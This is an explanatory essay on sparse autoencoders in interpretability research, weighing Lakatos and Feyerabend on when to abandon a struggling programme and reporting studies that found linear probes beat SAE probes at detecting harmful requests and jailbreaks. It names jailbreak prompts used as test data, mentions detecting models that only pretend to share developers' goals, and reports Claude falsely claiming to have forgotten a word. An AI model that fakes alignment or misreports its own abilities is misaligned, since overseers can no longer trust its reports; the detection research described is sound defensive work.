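# How long a struggling interpretability research programme deserves patience: the case of sparse autoencoders

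## What are sparse autoencoders, and why did researchers back them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that a person can read each direction as one concept. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and their close relatives as the field's most popular way to break a model into parts without specifying in advance what to look for.

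In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped prioritising SAEs because simpler methods had beaten them on practical tasks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, continued to use and extend them. The split raises the question of how long a struggling research programme deserves support, which the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend had argued over long before.

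### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. Interpretability researchers mostly think of an activation as an arrow. If the list has 512 numbers, the arrow runs from the origin to the point with those coordinates in a 512-dimensional space.

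Sometimes a number in the list, or a neuron, stands for one thing, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in a classic vision model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a reader learns very little from knowing that one of them is active.

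The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A model can therefore represent far more than n concepts by giving each its own direction. This causes some interference, because when one concept is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. The interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each appears in only a small share of texts, because overlapping concepts then seldom appear together.

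*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in networks small enough that the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They made a network squeeze five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

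That shows that superposition can occur, but not how well it describes a commercial language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". SAEs still rely on the superposition hypothesis, and on a second hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition holds, neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers need to find the directions instead. They could try to build models without superposition, but Elhage and colleagues expected such models to perform much worse. With SAEs, researchers can look for the directions in a trained model without changing it. The drawback is that nobody knows how many directions there are.

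Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a Google DeepMind paper of 2024, set out the standard design. An encoder takes an activation x and returns a code f, with one number for each entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix of learned weights, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code is much longer than the activation. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

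x' = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in the code, then adds up the results and the offset. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Many papers say "feature" instead, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that this word has come to mean several things. It also blurs the difference between what the SAE learned and what the model uses.

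Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = |x − x'|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the size of the code, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Because there are more latents than dimensions, many different codes can rebuild the same activation, and most of them are blends that nobody could interpret. The penalty drives most entries of the code to zero. Every direction in the dictionary must also have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every number in the code and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

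A small example shows the penalty at work. Take a plane, so that activations have two numbers, and a dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a similar illustration, with three colours in two dimensions. The three directions sum to zero. If the offsets are also zero, the code (2, 0, 0) reconstructs the activation (2, 0) exactly, as 2d₁. So does the code (3, 1, 1), because 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is 2d₁ plus the sum of all three directions, which is zero. Both codes therefore have zero reconstruction error, but the entries of the first add up to 2 and those of the second to 5. Their losses are 2λ and 5λ, so training favours the first. The first is also the one a person can read, with concept 1 present at strength 2 and the others absent.

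An encoder can find this code in one step. If the rows of W_e are the same three directions, multiplying W_e by (2, 0) gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns that into (2, 0, 0). But if concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂, and the same encoder returns (½, ½, 0), half the true strengths. This interference is why the scheme depends on overlapping concepts rarely occurring together.

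The penalty also makes the SAE systematically understate how strongly a concept is present, a fault researchers call shrinkage. If the SAE uses only the first latent, with strength a, the loss for (2, 0) is (2 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 2 − λ/2 instead of the true value, 2.

### Labels, probes and baselines

The latents in a trained SAE come without labels. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers read the texts that activate it most. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used an automated version of this. A language model reads some texts that activate the latent and writes a description, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The latent's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

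Latents can be readable without being useful. Testing their usefulness requires a downstream task, which is a practical job such as detecting harmful requests, and a baseline, which is a method that is simpler or needs fewer resources and that the new method has to beat. The usual baseline for SAEs is the linear probe. To build one, a researcher collects requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless", records the model's activation for each, and fits a single direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. A probe can succeed by picking up accidental patterns of wording in its training examples, so researchers also run an out-of-distribution test on data of a different kind, such as requests that are disguised or in another language.

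To train a probe, someone has to name a concept and gather labelled examples of it, then repeat the work for every other concept. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train, but it needs no labels, and one training run produces a whole dictionary of features.

In 2024 it was unclear how to compare the two. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that an SAE could do well on the usual measures (how few latents it uses, and how well the model still works when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations) but fail to help with interpretability tasks. They added that the field had not agreed on how to assess usefulness in downstream tasks.

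### From one layer to 34 million latents

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 started the surge of interest in SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open Pythia models, and the latents scored better than neurons, random directions, and the output of principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the final one. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported interpretable latents from a one-layer language model. Its SAE decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, by Anthropic's count.

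The main worry was that the method would not scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues addressed this in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

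One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they set this latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to bugs in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. The latents were also not just copies of individual neurons. For 82% of those that Templeton and colleagues checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

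They also found latents for deception, flattery and biological weapons, which is a large part of why people worried about AI safety took notice. But the paper "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many looked as if they might be.

Google DeepMind's team had also committed heavily to SAEs by then, and in a progress update it gave its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Its gated SAE, introduced in a 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, was designed to reduce shrinkage by separating the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of how strongly it is active. On models of up to 7 billion parameters (learned weights), it needed about half as many active latents as the older kind of SAE for a comparable reconstruction. But when researchers rated latents without knowing which kind of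 SAE they came from, they found the two kinds about equally readable. The clear gain on the training measures had brought at best a small gain in readability, which was what researchers wanted those measures to improve.

Still, researchers had a reasonable case for continuing in 2024. They had a theory of why neurons were hard to interpret and a method that followed from it. The method had worked on a one-layer model and then on a commercial one, and Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell fairly regularly as they used more computing power.

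### Two different hopes

What people expected all this to lead to is less simple, because researchers had two hopes for SAEs and often stated them together.

One hope was to decompose a model completely and accurately. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say with confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They argued that listing every feature in a model would bring researchers much closer to showing that the machinery for a given behaviour is absent. An incomplete list can't rule anything out, and the results of 2024 fell well short of this hope. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. About 65% of that dictionary's latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or fragments of words). The team thought it quite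 likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the full set of features, and that finding all of them with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had. Accuracy was also a problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reduced its performance at predicting text to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

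Researchers also hoped to discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for. In one experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although it cannot. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they artificially increased that latent's activation, Claude produced the word and explained that it could not forget things. They remarked that they might not have predicted this latent in advance. Someone who had not predicted it would be unlikely to build a probe for it. They also cited Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had first guessed that it tracked "black piece" and "white piece" and searched for those concepts, but it tracked "my piece" and "the opponent's piece". *Position* (2025) puts this hope in its subtitle, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

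Discovering unexpected features does not require a complete list of features, although Elhage and colleagues had treated the two as one goal, reasoning that a complete list would also catch the "unknown unknowns". An investigator can still learn something new from one latent in a dictionary that lacks 40% of the London boroughs, so long as they check the lead by other means and do not take the absence of a latent as proof of anything.

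A result that is bad for one of these hopes can therefore be nearly irrelevant to the other. Researchers who wanted the full decomposition have to worry about every concept the SAE misses and about the part of the activations that the reconstruction leaves out. Those who wanted discoveries can accept both problems, but should worry if years of searching turn up nothing that a simpler method would have missed. Strictly, neither hope requires an SAE to beat a linear probe at detecting a concept that people have already named and labelled. But if latents really are the model's own concepts, it would be odd for them to do badly at this.

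## Can any deadline survive Feyerabend's objection?

Lakatos used "research programme" to mean a series of theories built on the same central assumptions. He called a programme progressive while it successfully predicted new facts and degenerating when it did not. He wanted critics to be lenient with new programmes, which have not had time to show results. Feyerabend agreed with much of this, but he thought Lakatos had never explained when the leniency should end and could not do so without undermining his own position.

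The argument takes up less than a page in section 9 of Feyerabend's essay *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). In steps, it goes like this:

1. Under the simplest version of Karl Popper's falsificationism, scientists reject a theory as soon as the evidence contradicts it. Lakatos complained that this kills good theories, because a faulty theory may improve.
2. Lakatos therefore gives theories time, and judges them with hindsight by whether their programme progressed or degenerated.
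3. But a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a much longer advance, so a bad record up to today is not yet a reason to stop today.
4. Lakatos's standards can therefore affect what people do only if they come with a time limit.
5. Against any time limit, a supporter of the programme can ask: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos's reason for waiting at all, that the theory may improve, is also a reason for waiting longer.
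6. Without a time limit, then, the standards are empty, because nobody knows when to apply them. With one, they are premature in much the way that Lakatos said Popper's were.

Step 5 contains two worries. The much less serious one is that any deadline is arbitrary, since a programme given three years could just as well be given three years and a day. Voting ages and speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and they are still useful. Even if one more day is never decisive, a wait can still be too long.

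The serious worry is that a programme may recover after its deadline has passed. Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, points to heliocentrism and atomism as ideas that were not confirmed on any convenient schedule. A deadline is therefore justified only if a programme's chance of recovery falls as its failures accumulate, or if something besides that chance matters to the decision.

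### Caterpillars and butterflies

Feyerabend gave a fuller version of his objection in chapter 16 of the first edition of *Against Method* (1975). A blog post, *Feyerabend 16* (2018), reproduces long passages from it. He argues that a declining programme might recover, just as a faulty new theory might improve, so if it is unwise to reject the new theory, it is also unwise to reject the declining programme. He compares the recovery to a butterfly emerging when the caterpillar is at its lowest point. He concludes that nobody can rationally criticise a scientist for sticking to a degenerating programme or for leaving it, so Lakatos's standards are compatible with every choice.

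Inductivists want scientists to drop theories that lack evidence, and falsificationists want them to drop theories that predict no more than their predecessors did. Feyerabend argued that Lakatos could make no such demand, because Lakatos wanted to give research programmes a "breathing space" and his reasons for it apply no matter how much time has passed.

This conclusion is a little too strong. If a programme might recover, no rule can prove that its supporters are wrong to stay, but they can still be making a bad bet, and others can criticise them for it. Someone who stays for a one-in-a-hundred chance of recovery, when a rival programme offers an even chance of success, has made a questionable choice. Feyerabend's best answer is that nobody knows these chances, and that Lakatos's standards do not supply them.

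Feyerabend also did not mean that scientists should stop caring which theory is better. In a 1987 preface, which also appears in the third edition of *Against Method* (1993), he denied that "anything goes" was a principle of his and called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". Farrell reads the whole chapter as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that uses an opponent's premises to derive a conclusion the opponent cannot accept. On that reading, Feyerabend was showing what follows from Lakatos's view of rationality and did not himself believe that science is irrational.

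### Tenacity and proliferation

Feyerabend's own account of how scientists should treat a theory in trouble rests on two principles. Under the principle of tenacity, scientists should choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick with it despite considerable difficulties. Under the principle of proliferation, they should keep inventing alternatives, even when the accepted theory seems to have no problems.

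In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend defended tenacity partly because theories can develop until they explain the facts that once counted against them. Experiments can also mislead. He noted that it took about 25 years to explain the disturbances in D. C. Miller's repetition of the Michelson–Morley experiment, a test involving the speed of light, and that the physicist H. A. Lorentz had given up in despair long before. A test of one theory also usually depends on other theories. To check Copernicus's astronomy with a telescope, people needed to know how telescopes and eyes work, and nobody could expect that knowledge to develop at the same time as the astronomy. A new theory can therefore fail a test because another science that the test depends on is not yet developed enough.

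Under Feyerabend's principle of tenacity, scientists choose the most promising theory and keep it despite its difficulties, so awkward facts alone cannot make them drop it. A rival theory can, if it makes those difficulties more obvious and promises to solve them. The principle then favours switching, because the rival has become the more promising choice. This is why Feyerabend also needed proliferation, the development of rival theories. He thought scientists did both all the time in good science, and he credited Lakatos with seeing this.

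So Feyerabend did offer a way to end a commitment without setting a date, which is to leave when something better turns up. By that standard, the quality of a struggling programme's rivals matters more than the programme's age.

Feyerabend's position is less helpful to anyone with a budget. He wrote that with proliferation everyone may follow their own inclinations and science will benefit, which is easy to accept if the only resource needed is a philosopher's time. A laboratory with a fixed number of researchers and computers cannot develop every idea, so it has to judge which ones are promising. In the 1993 edition of *Against Method*, Feyerabend denied that scientists have any special way to do this. If that is right, his own advice to stick with the most promising theory is hard to follow.

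### Appraisal and advice

Lakatos's main answer was that he had never tried to tell scientists what to do. In a 1971 paper that Farrell quotes, he accused Feyerabend and the historian Thomas Kuhn of confusing the appraisal of a programme with firm advice about whether to work on it. He thought a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after", but must not hide the programme's poor record or the risk of staying with it.

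This answer avoids a premature deadline by setting no deadline. Feyerabend replied that it leaves the standards empty and makes Lakatos's position "anarchism in disguise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) develops this political comparison by imagining a state whose police can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini (2013) turned the two men's writings into an imaginary conversation, in which Feyerabend compares Lakatos's scientist to a thief who may steal as much as he likes and still count as honest if he admits it.

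The comparison with the thief is unfair in one respect. A duty to report failures does restrict what a programme's supporters may say about it. Funders and young researchers who know the programme's record can then act on it, even if no rule obliges them to. But the duty restricts only what supporters say, so it does not settle whether a funder who has read an honest report should pay for another year.

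Lakatos did give funders an answer, but it damaged his defence. In the same paper he wrote that journal editors should refuse to publish the papers that supporters of a degenerating programme would typically write, since these would mostly repeat old positions or explain away bad results. He also wrote that research foundations should refuse to fund these supporters. This brings back the problem of the deadline, because an editor or a foundation has to decide when to start refusing. Lakatos admitted that such decisions would be controversial and said it must be possible to appeal them. Farrell asks how people who can neither publish nor get funding could make their case in an appeal.

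Feyerabend's explanation was that Lakatos had combined his standards with an attitude towards degeneration. The standards fit equally well with a conservative attitude, on which degeneration is reason enough to abandon a programme, and a liberal one, on which it makes no difference. If the conservatives win, Feyerabend argued, they win through power and only use the standards to describe their victory.

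Lakatos needed a reason to think that a programme's past record is a guide to its future in order to connect appraisal with advice. He came close to providing one when he urged Popper to accept a "whiff of 'inductivism'", the conjecture that theories with a good record of risky predictions are more likely to be near the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Lakatos needed this principle as much as Popper did. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos uses it to suggest that the scientific community might give most, but not all, of its money and talent to the progressive programme.

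If Lakatos's conjecture is right and bad records predict bad futures, the chance of recovery falls as failures accumulate, as a deadline requires. But the conjecture gives no rate for that fall, and Lakatos offered it as a speculation he could not prove. According to the encyclopedia entry, his surviving letters contain no developed answer to Feyerabend, and the problem is still open.

### The Urbach case

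Lakatos's method did produce verdicts, and one of them had an embarrassing history. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, applied the method to two rival programmes of IQ research. One explained differences between groups in average test scores by environment, and the other by heredity. Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with the hereditarian one.

Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported massive rises in IQ scores between generations in fourteen nations, now known as the Flynn effect. Heredity could not explain these rises, because the people with the higher scores were the children and grandchildren of those with the lower ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the discovery put the supposedly degenerating programme ahead. The case serves here only as an example of a reversed appraisal, since explaining differences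 between generations does not settle what causes every other difference in scores.

A defender of Lakatos can say that Urbach's appraisal may have been correct for 1974. Lakatos had always allowed that programmes can recover, so a later recovery does not prove the earlier appraisal wrong. This defence is reasonable as long as nobody acts on the appraisal. A foundation following Lakatos's funding advice in 1974 would have stopped funding the side that later did better. Even a ten-year limit would have run out three years before Flynn's paper.

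One reversal shows that late recoveries happen, but a funder needs to know how common they are. The famous examples are a poor guide, because people remember heliocentrism and atomism for having recovered, and few historians write about programmes that declined and never did. A funder who relied only on the famous examples would be much too patient.

### Musgrave's advice to the community

Alan Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, tried to rescue the method in *Method or Madness?* (1976). As Farrell summarises the proposal, a philosopher may have no specific advice for an individual scientist but can still advise the scientific community that most scientists should work on the most promising programme and fewer on a degenerating one.

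Musgrave's advice avoids the charge of emptiness, at least for anyone who controls a large budget, because a community that put nearly all its people into a degenerating programme would be ignoring it. It also reduces the danger of stopping too early, because a programme can shrink without ending. A foundation that followed the advice in 1974 would have moved money away from environmental research on IQ but left some people working on it.

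But nearly any division of people fits this advice unless it specifies how many should remain and how quickly the others should leave. If it does, a supporter can ask why the cuts could not wait another year. This objection is weaker against a cut than against a closure, because cutting too early does less harm. It still applies, though, and below some size a programme may have too few people to achieve anything. The size of each share also depends on how the members of a community divide their work, which is a separate problem.

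The advice that most people should work on the other programme does not tell a single researcher whether she should be one of them. It also gives little guidance to a small laboratory that cannot usefully split its team. The laboratory can keep everyone on a degenerating programme and reasonably claim to belong to the minority that Musgrave wanted.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, and he argued that scientists should accept the one that has solved the most important problems so far. To pursue a theory is to work on it, and he thought this could be rational even if the theory has solved fewer problems, provided it is currently making progress faster than its rivals.

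The distinction clears up an ambiguity in Lakatos. "Rejecting" a programme could mean that people stop relying on its results or that they stop working on it, and a reason for one need not be a reason for the other. A safety team can use linear probes to detect harmful requests because they work better today, and still study SAEs because those may work better later. Losing to a simple baseline therefore does not settle whether research on SAEs should continue.

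Laudan's view also provides a test of whether leniency is still justified. A young programme that is far behind its rivals can still deserve support if it is catching up, but if it is improving more slowly than they are, its rate of progress is no longer a reason to support it.

Laudan's standard still faces the other half of the dilemma, because someone has to choose the period over which to measure the rate of progress. A programme that produces one major result every ten years will seem stagnant in most three-year periods, and its supporters can always ask for a longer one. A programme at its lowest point also has a low rate of progress by definition, so a funder who follows the rate will abandon Feyerabend's caterpillar just before it changes. Laudan's supporters could reply that it is always rational to pursue the fastest programme but not irrational to pursue a slower one. But then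 the standard never requires anyone to leave a programme, which makes it empty again.

### A deadline based on cost

Another reply is that a deadline can be useful even if it is not evidence about truth. Researchers and computers that go to one programme cannot go to another, so at some point it is better to use them elsewhere, even if the first programme might still succeed. Farrell cites a similar idea in a recollection by the philosopher Marjorie Grene. She recalled that Lakatos developed his method because science depends on public or industrial money, and funders need to know which programmes are likely to produce results. Farrell thinks this would make the method a theory of science policy and not of rationality, but that is hardly a drawback for someone who has to decide what to fund.

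To illustrate the reply with invented numbers, suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a programme can work at all and that, if it can, each year of effort has a 50% chance of producing the breakthrough. Suppose also that the breakthrough is worth eight years of the team's other work. The chance of a breakthrough in the first year is ½ × ½ = ¼, so that year is worth 8 × ¼ = 2 years of other work, and the team should stay.

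If the first year produces no breakthrough, the team should become less confident that the programme can work. A year without a breakthrough is certain if the programme cannot work but only 50% likely if it can, so the probability that it can work falls from ½ to ¼ / (¼ + ½) = ⅓. The second year is then worth 8 × ⅓ × ½, or about 1.3 years of other work, so the team should stay. After another failure the probability is 1/5 and the third year is worth only 0.8 years of other work, so the team should leave after two years.

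This answers the question "why not wait a little longer?", because a third year on the programme is likely to produce less than a year of other work. It also shows that the standard has content, since under it this team should stop. But the answer depends on the estimates. If the team had begun with 90% confidence that the programme could work, it would have stayed for five years by the same calculation. If it had been completely certain, no number of failures would have changed its mind, every year would have seemed worth four years of other work, and it would never have left. Two sensible groups can therefore set very different deadlines for the same programme, even if they agree on every result.

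The calculation also depends on the assumption that past failures are evidence about the future, which Lakatos wanted Popper to grant. Someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to lower the estimate after a bad year. Most people who fund research accept some version of it, but neither Lakatos nor the calculation has justified it.

A deadline of this kind largely survives Feyerabend's objection as a decision about one project, because his target was permanent standards that are supposed to hold throughout the history of science. In the 1993 edition of *Against Method*, he argued that projects should be judged individually, and observed that government agencies had already started to fund them that way. A cost-based deadline applies to one project and one budget, and it does not imply that people who stay are irrational. They may have different estimates, cheaper resources, or no better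 use for their time.

A programme can still recover after the deadline. A team that leaves after two years will sometimes leave just before a breakthrough, which is an acceptable loss under the calculation. The team may never discover its mistake, because a programme that nobody works on produces no new evidence. That is less likely if another group carries on, since its results can show that the first team left too early.

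## Why did Google DeepMind deprioritise sparse autoencoders in 2025?

By early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, but it had no good way to tell how well they worked. An SAE's dictionary can't be checked against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of them. The team therefore tested SAEs against linear probes on a practical task. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the result and the team's decision to deprioritise SAE research in an informal post.

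Google DeepMind's researchers had already lost faith in one of the two hopes for SAEs, that they would find a complete set of a model's true concepts. They thought current SAEs were clearly far from doing this, and they were unsure whether such a set exists. The other hope was that an imperfect SAE could still help someone debug a strange failure, or work out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with such hard problems, they should already let researchers do something new on easier ones.

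By then, SAEs had been one of the field's most popular topics for about a year and a half, so it was reasonable to ask for a practical success, although a supporter of a young programme could reject that demand.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests, including requests with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that trick a model into answering something it would normally refuse. The important test was out of distribution, on jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data. Attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, so anyone who monitors a real chatbot faces the same problem.

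The Google DeepMind team expected a linear probe to do at least as well as an SAE on familiar data, because the probe learns from labels, but they expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B, the model they used, has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation, so it can pick up many faint patterns that happen to separate the training examples. A sparse probe reads only a few of the SAE's latents. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each, a sparse probe should find those latents and pick up little else.

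The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probing was most reliable. The data came from several public collections and one internal one:

| | Training data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (harmless ones) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that look toxic but are not, and an internal set of chats |
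| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a string of text optimised to break safety training | Two other prompts, known as "Evil Confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless rewrites | "Count the words in this text"; "ignore this instruction" | "Repeat this in capitals"; "find synonyms for the key words" |
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless rewrites keep a request's alarming words but change what the user is asking for, so a probe that reacts only to those words will misclassify the rewrites. When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training data to make the final test harder.

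### Linear probes won

Smith and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data, and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. A probe that read a single latent could not fit the training data. With five or more latents most of the gap disappeared, and with about 20 the probe fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind. But on the out-of-distribution data it was distinctly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team tried between 2 and 50 latents, and two ways of choosing them, with similar results. It plotted these scores but did not tabulate them.

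The team also tested whether its SAEs' training data explained the gap to the linear probe. It had trained its existing SAEs for chat models on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real replies from the model, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. Training new SAEs on chat data and giving the old ones further training on it worked about equally well, but either approach closed only about half of the gap. Several variations, such as resetting some of the latents before the extra training, made no significant difference.

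The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which draws on every latent rather than a handful. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution data. After the extra chat training, the out-of-distribution gap was still 0.039. The limit on the number of latents was therefore not the whole problem, because the SAE had also discarded information that the probe needed to generalise.

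SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The team removed this and similar formatting differences before the final comparison. That made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

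Another weakness of the test was that the linear probe scored 0.999, which left the SAE almost no room to do better. The experiment could therefore show that SAEs were worse than a simple method on this task, but it was unlikely to reveal an advantage.

### What the failure could mean

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe limited to a few latents would do badly even with a perfect SAE. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly, or missed some of them. Or it may have represented accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, so that a sparse probe was no more likely to use the relevant ones.

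If the SAE had learned the concepts badly, better training might solve the problem. If harmful intent cannot be built from a few latents, SAEs may be the wrong tool for finding it. Harmful intent might also be a vague concept that depends on the labellers' values, but then it would be surprising that the linear probe generalised so well. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once and said it could not draw a clear conclusion, but it still thought the result was a bad sign for the practical use of SAEs.

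### A comparison on 113 datasets

A single task can be unrepresentative, and this one was too easy for the baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison. They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

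They expected linear probes to win when data is plentiful, so they concentrated on four conditions in which it is hard to train a good probe:

- very little training data, from 1,024 examples down to 2;
- unbalanced data, in which as few as 5% of the examples belong to one of the two classes;
- wrong labels, with up to half of the labels flipped at random;
- test data of a different kind, such as the same task in another language.

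The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents as input.

With so many methods and datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes score best by luck. To avoid counting such cases, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each dataset, they picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. If SAEs are a useful addition to a researcher's tools, the second score should be higher on average.

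Adding SAE probes to the available methods did not meaningfully improve results when validation data was used to choose the probe for each dataset. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes were chosen for up to 40 datasets, still without meaningful improvement. This procedure does not work if the validation data is itself misleading, so for wrong labels and unfamiliar test data, an SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and did worse on unfamiliar data.

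In one failure, a latent that could tell almost perfectly whether an English text contained the phrase "living room", with a score of 0.99, did much worse in French. Its score dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was closer to a detector for the English phrase than for the concept of a living room.

They also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers had spent more than a year improving SAEs on the usual training measures, and the gains had not clearly carried over to this task. This matters to anyone who would judge SAEs by their rate of progress, as Laudan would.

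### Early gains that disappeared

The two lead researchers described how they reached this result in a separate post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and several times thought they had found an advantage, but each time it shrank or vanished when they tried harder to find a good baseline.

SAE probes seemed to win on some of the datasets with many wrong labels when the researchers compared each method's best test scores. But nobody can know those scores in advance, and when the researchers chose the method by its validation score instead, they could no longer reliably pick the winner.

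Kantamneni and colleagues then tested probes that use a whole prompt instead of only its last token. An Anthropic team had reported in 2024 that SAEs had a slight advantage in this setting, on a task about biological misuse. When Kantamneni's team took each latent's highest value across the prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. After the team added a baseline that learns which parts of the prompt to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%.

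The most promising use of SAEs was finding faults in datasets. One latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences was often active on sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labelled as correct. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted about 25% of the labels. Another latent showed that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers believed that only SAEs could reveal such things until Nanda suggested looking at the text that most activated an ordinary linear probe, which also worked.

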